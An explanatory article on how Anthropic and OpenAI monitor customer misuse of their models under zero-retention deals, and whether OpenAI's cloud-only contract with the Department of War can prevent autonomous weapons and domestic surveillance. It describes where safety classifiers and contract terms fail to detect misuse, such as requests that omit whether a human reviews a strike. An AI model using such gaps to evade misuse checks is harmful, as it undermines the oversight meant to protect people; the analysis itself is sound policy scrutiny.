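Under zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it could count an account's flags even without the text. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it may also keep flagged conversations for up to two years. But if a suspicious question arrived today, Anthropic couldn't go back and reread last week's harmless-looking ones.

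OpenAI makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. If it needs to investigate a severe risk, it can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models. It must first notify the customer in writing, which would also alert a customer who was misusing the models.

Anthropic decided it needed 30 days of records for its strongest models, partly to detect espionage and extortion campaigns. To reassure customers, it allowed only a small group of approved staff to read retained conversations and recorded each time they did so in a log they can't alter. In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, the company predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same.

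OpenAI didn't follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions while OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of any problem. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Customers can store the records in their cloud accounts, and Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials.

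The companies differ over who responds to an alert. Anthropic's system sends alerts to the customer, whose staff can investigate without any Anthropic employee reading the text. That should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's credentials or a bank employee is misusing the model, because the bank wants to know. It would work badly if the customer were a shell company run by the attackers, who would then receive the alert. OpenAI also receives a limited signal and can use it to decide whether to act, but its staff can't read the conversation to check for a false alarm unless the customer shares it.

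Anthropic mostly offers its system to established companies, which are less likely to be fronts for criminals. While it was building the system, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, which meant temporarily giving up records it had called essential. By December, customers of the Fable and Mythos models generally had to accept 30 days of retention or use the new system.

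### Can a cloud-only contract rule out autonomous weapons?

The boldest public claim for this kind of control concerns the US military, which can keep secrets from its suppliers. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) with models for classified work. Hours before OpenAI announced the deal, the department's head, Pete Hegseth, had ordered it to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

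OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two prohibitions and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. OpenAI argued that its prohibitions were more enforceable than those in earlier agreements, which had relied mainly on usage policies. Its argument about weapons has two premises:

1. A fully autonomous weapon has to carry its AI model on board.
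2. OpenAI supplies its models only from the cloud, and not for "edge" devices such as a drone's computer.

If both are true, no fully autonomous weapon can run on an OpenAI model. OpenAI also runs its own safety classifiers on the department's requests and said this would let it independently verify that nobody crossed its red lines.

The second premise is stronger. As long as OpenAI keeps the model files on servers it controls, the department can't install the model in a drone. It might in principle train a smaller model on the model's answers, but that would be a different and probably weaker model.

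The first premise is much less secure. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains the reasoning, which is that an enemy could cut a weapon's connection to a distant data centre. That risk makes a cloud-controlled weapon less dependable, but not impossible. A gun guarding a base could be connected by cable, for example, and some enemies have little ability to jam radio signals.

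A weapon can also run some of its AI on board and the rest in the cloud. According to Transformer, drones of the kind used in Ukraine often carry a small vision model for split-second judgements and do everything else in the cloud. The Atlantic reported that Anthropic rejected OpenAI's premise for this reason, and its reporter described the distinction between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient". A source told The Verge that most of the decisions leading up to a strike involve powerful algorithms in the cloud, even if a local machine makes the last one. An OpenAI model might choose the target and plan the attack without running on the drone.

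Whether OpenAI's claim is true therefore depends on what counts as a fully autonomous weapon, which has no agreed definition. If the term covers only the computer that guides the final strike, cloud-only deployment rules out most realistic cases. If it covers the whole process from finding a target to hitting it, OpenAI's models could carry out much of that process.

The classifiers have the same difficulty with a military request as with a phishing email. Suppose someone sends a photograph and asks which vehicle is a missile launcher. The answer might go to an officer who checks it for an hour, or to software that immediately launches a drone. The request could be identical in both cases. The Verge's source said that a classifier couldn't confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to attack. A classifier might catch a request that openly described an automated strike, but the department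 could leave that detail out without meaning to hide it.

The source also said that OpenAI's classifiers wouldn't be allowed to block an action the government had determined was legal, but OpenAI said it kept "full discretion" over its safety systems. These statements are hard to reconcile, and Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the full contract isn't public. A few days after the deal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions" about what the Pentagon does with the technology.

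Cloud-only deployment does nothing to prevent domestic surveillance, because a model can analyse millions of phone records from a data centre. To enforce its ban on domestic surveillance, OpenAI has to rely on its classifiers, its staff and the contract.

The contract permits "all lawful purposes", with exceptions. One bars the department from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". How much this prohibits depends on what those rules require. The main one is Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Rosen points out that the directive is internal policy, so the department can revise it without Congress.

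OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. The published passage only partly supports this. It dates the directive to January 2023 in the clause on how the department must test autonomous systems, but gives no date in the clause on human control. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle this.

On 2 March OpenAI and the department added stronger language on surveillance to their agreement. The new clause bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data the government has bought. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The amendment clarifies what the department promised, but makes the promise depend partly on intention,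 which is the hardest thing for a classifier to detect. Rosen notes that neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners.

OpenAI's staff may be the best safeguard against misuse that looks innocent in the text of a request. The company said that engineers with security clearances would work alongside the department, and that cleared safety researchers would also be involved. Someone who helps set up a targeting system can see whether its output goes to an officer or straight to a weapon. But staff can see only the projects the department shows them, and secrecy rules may limit whom they can tell.

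OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the department broke it. To do that, OpenAI would have to find out about the breach and be willing to confront a customer that had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rosen argues that contracts can't substitute for public rules on military AI, and that OpenAI and the department negotiated this one quickly, in private and without oversight from Congress.
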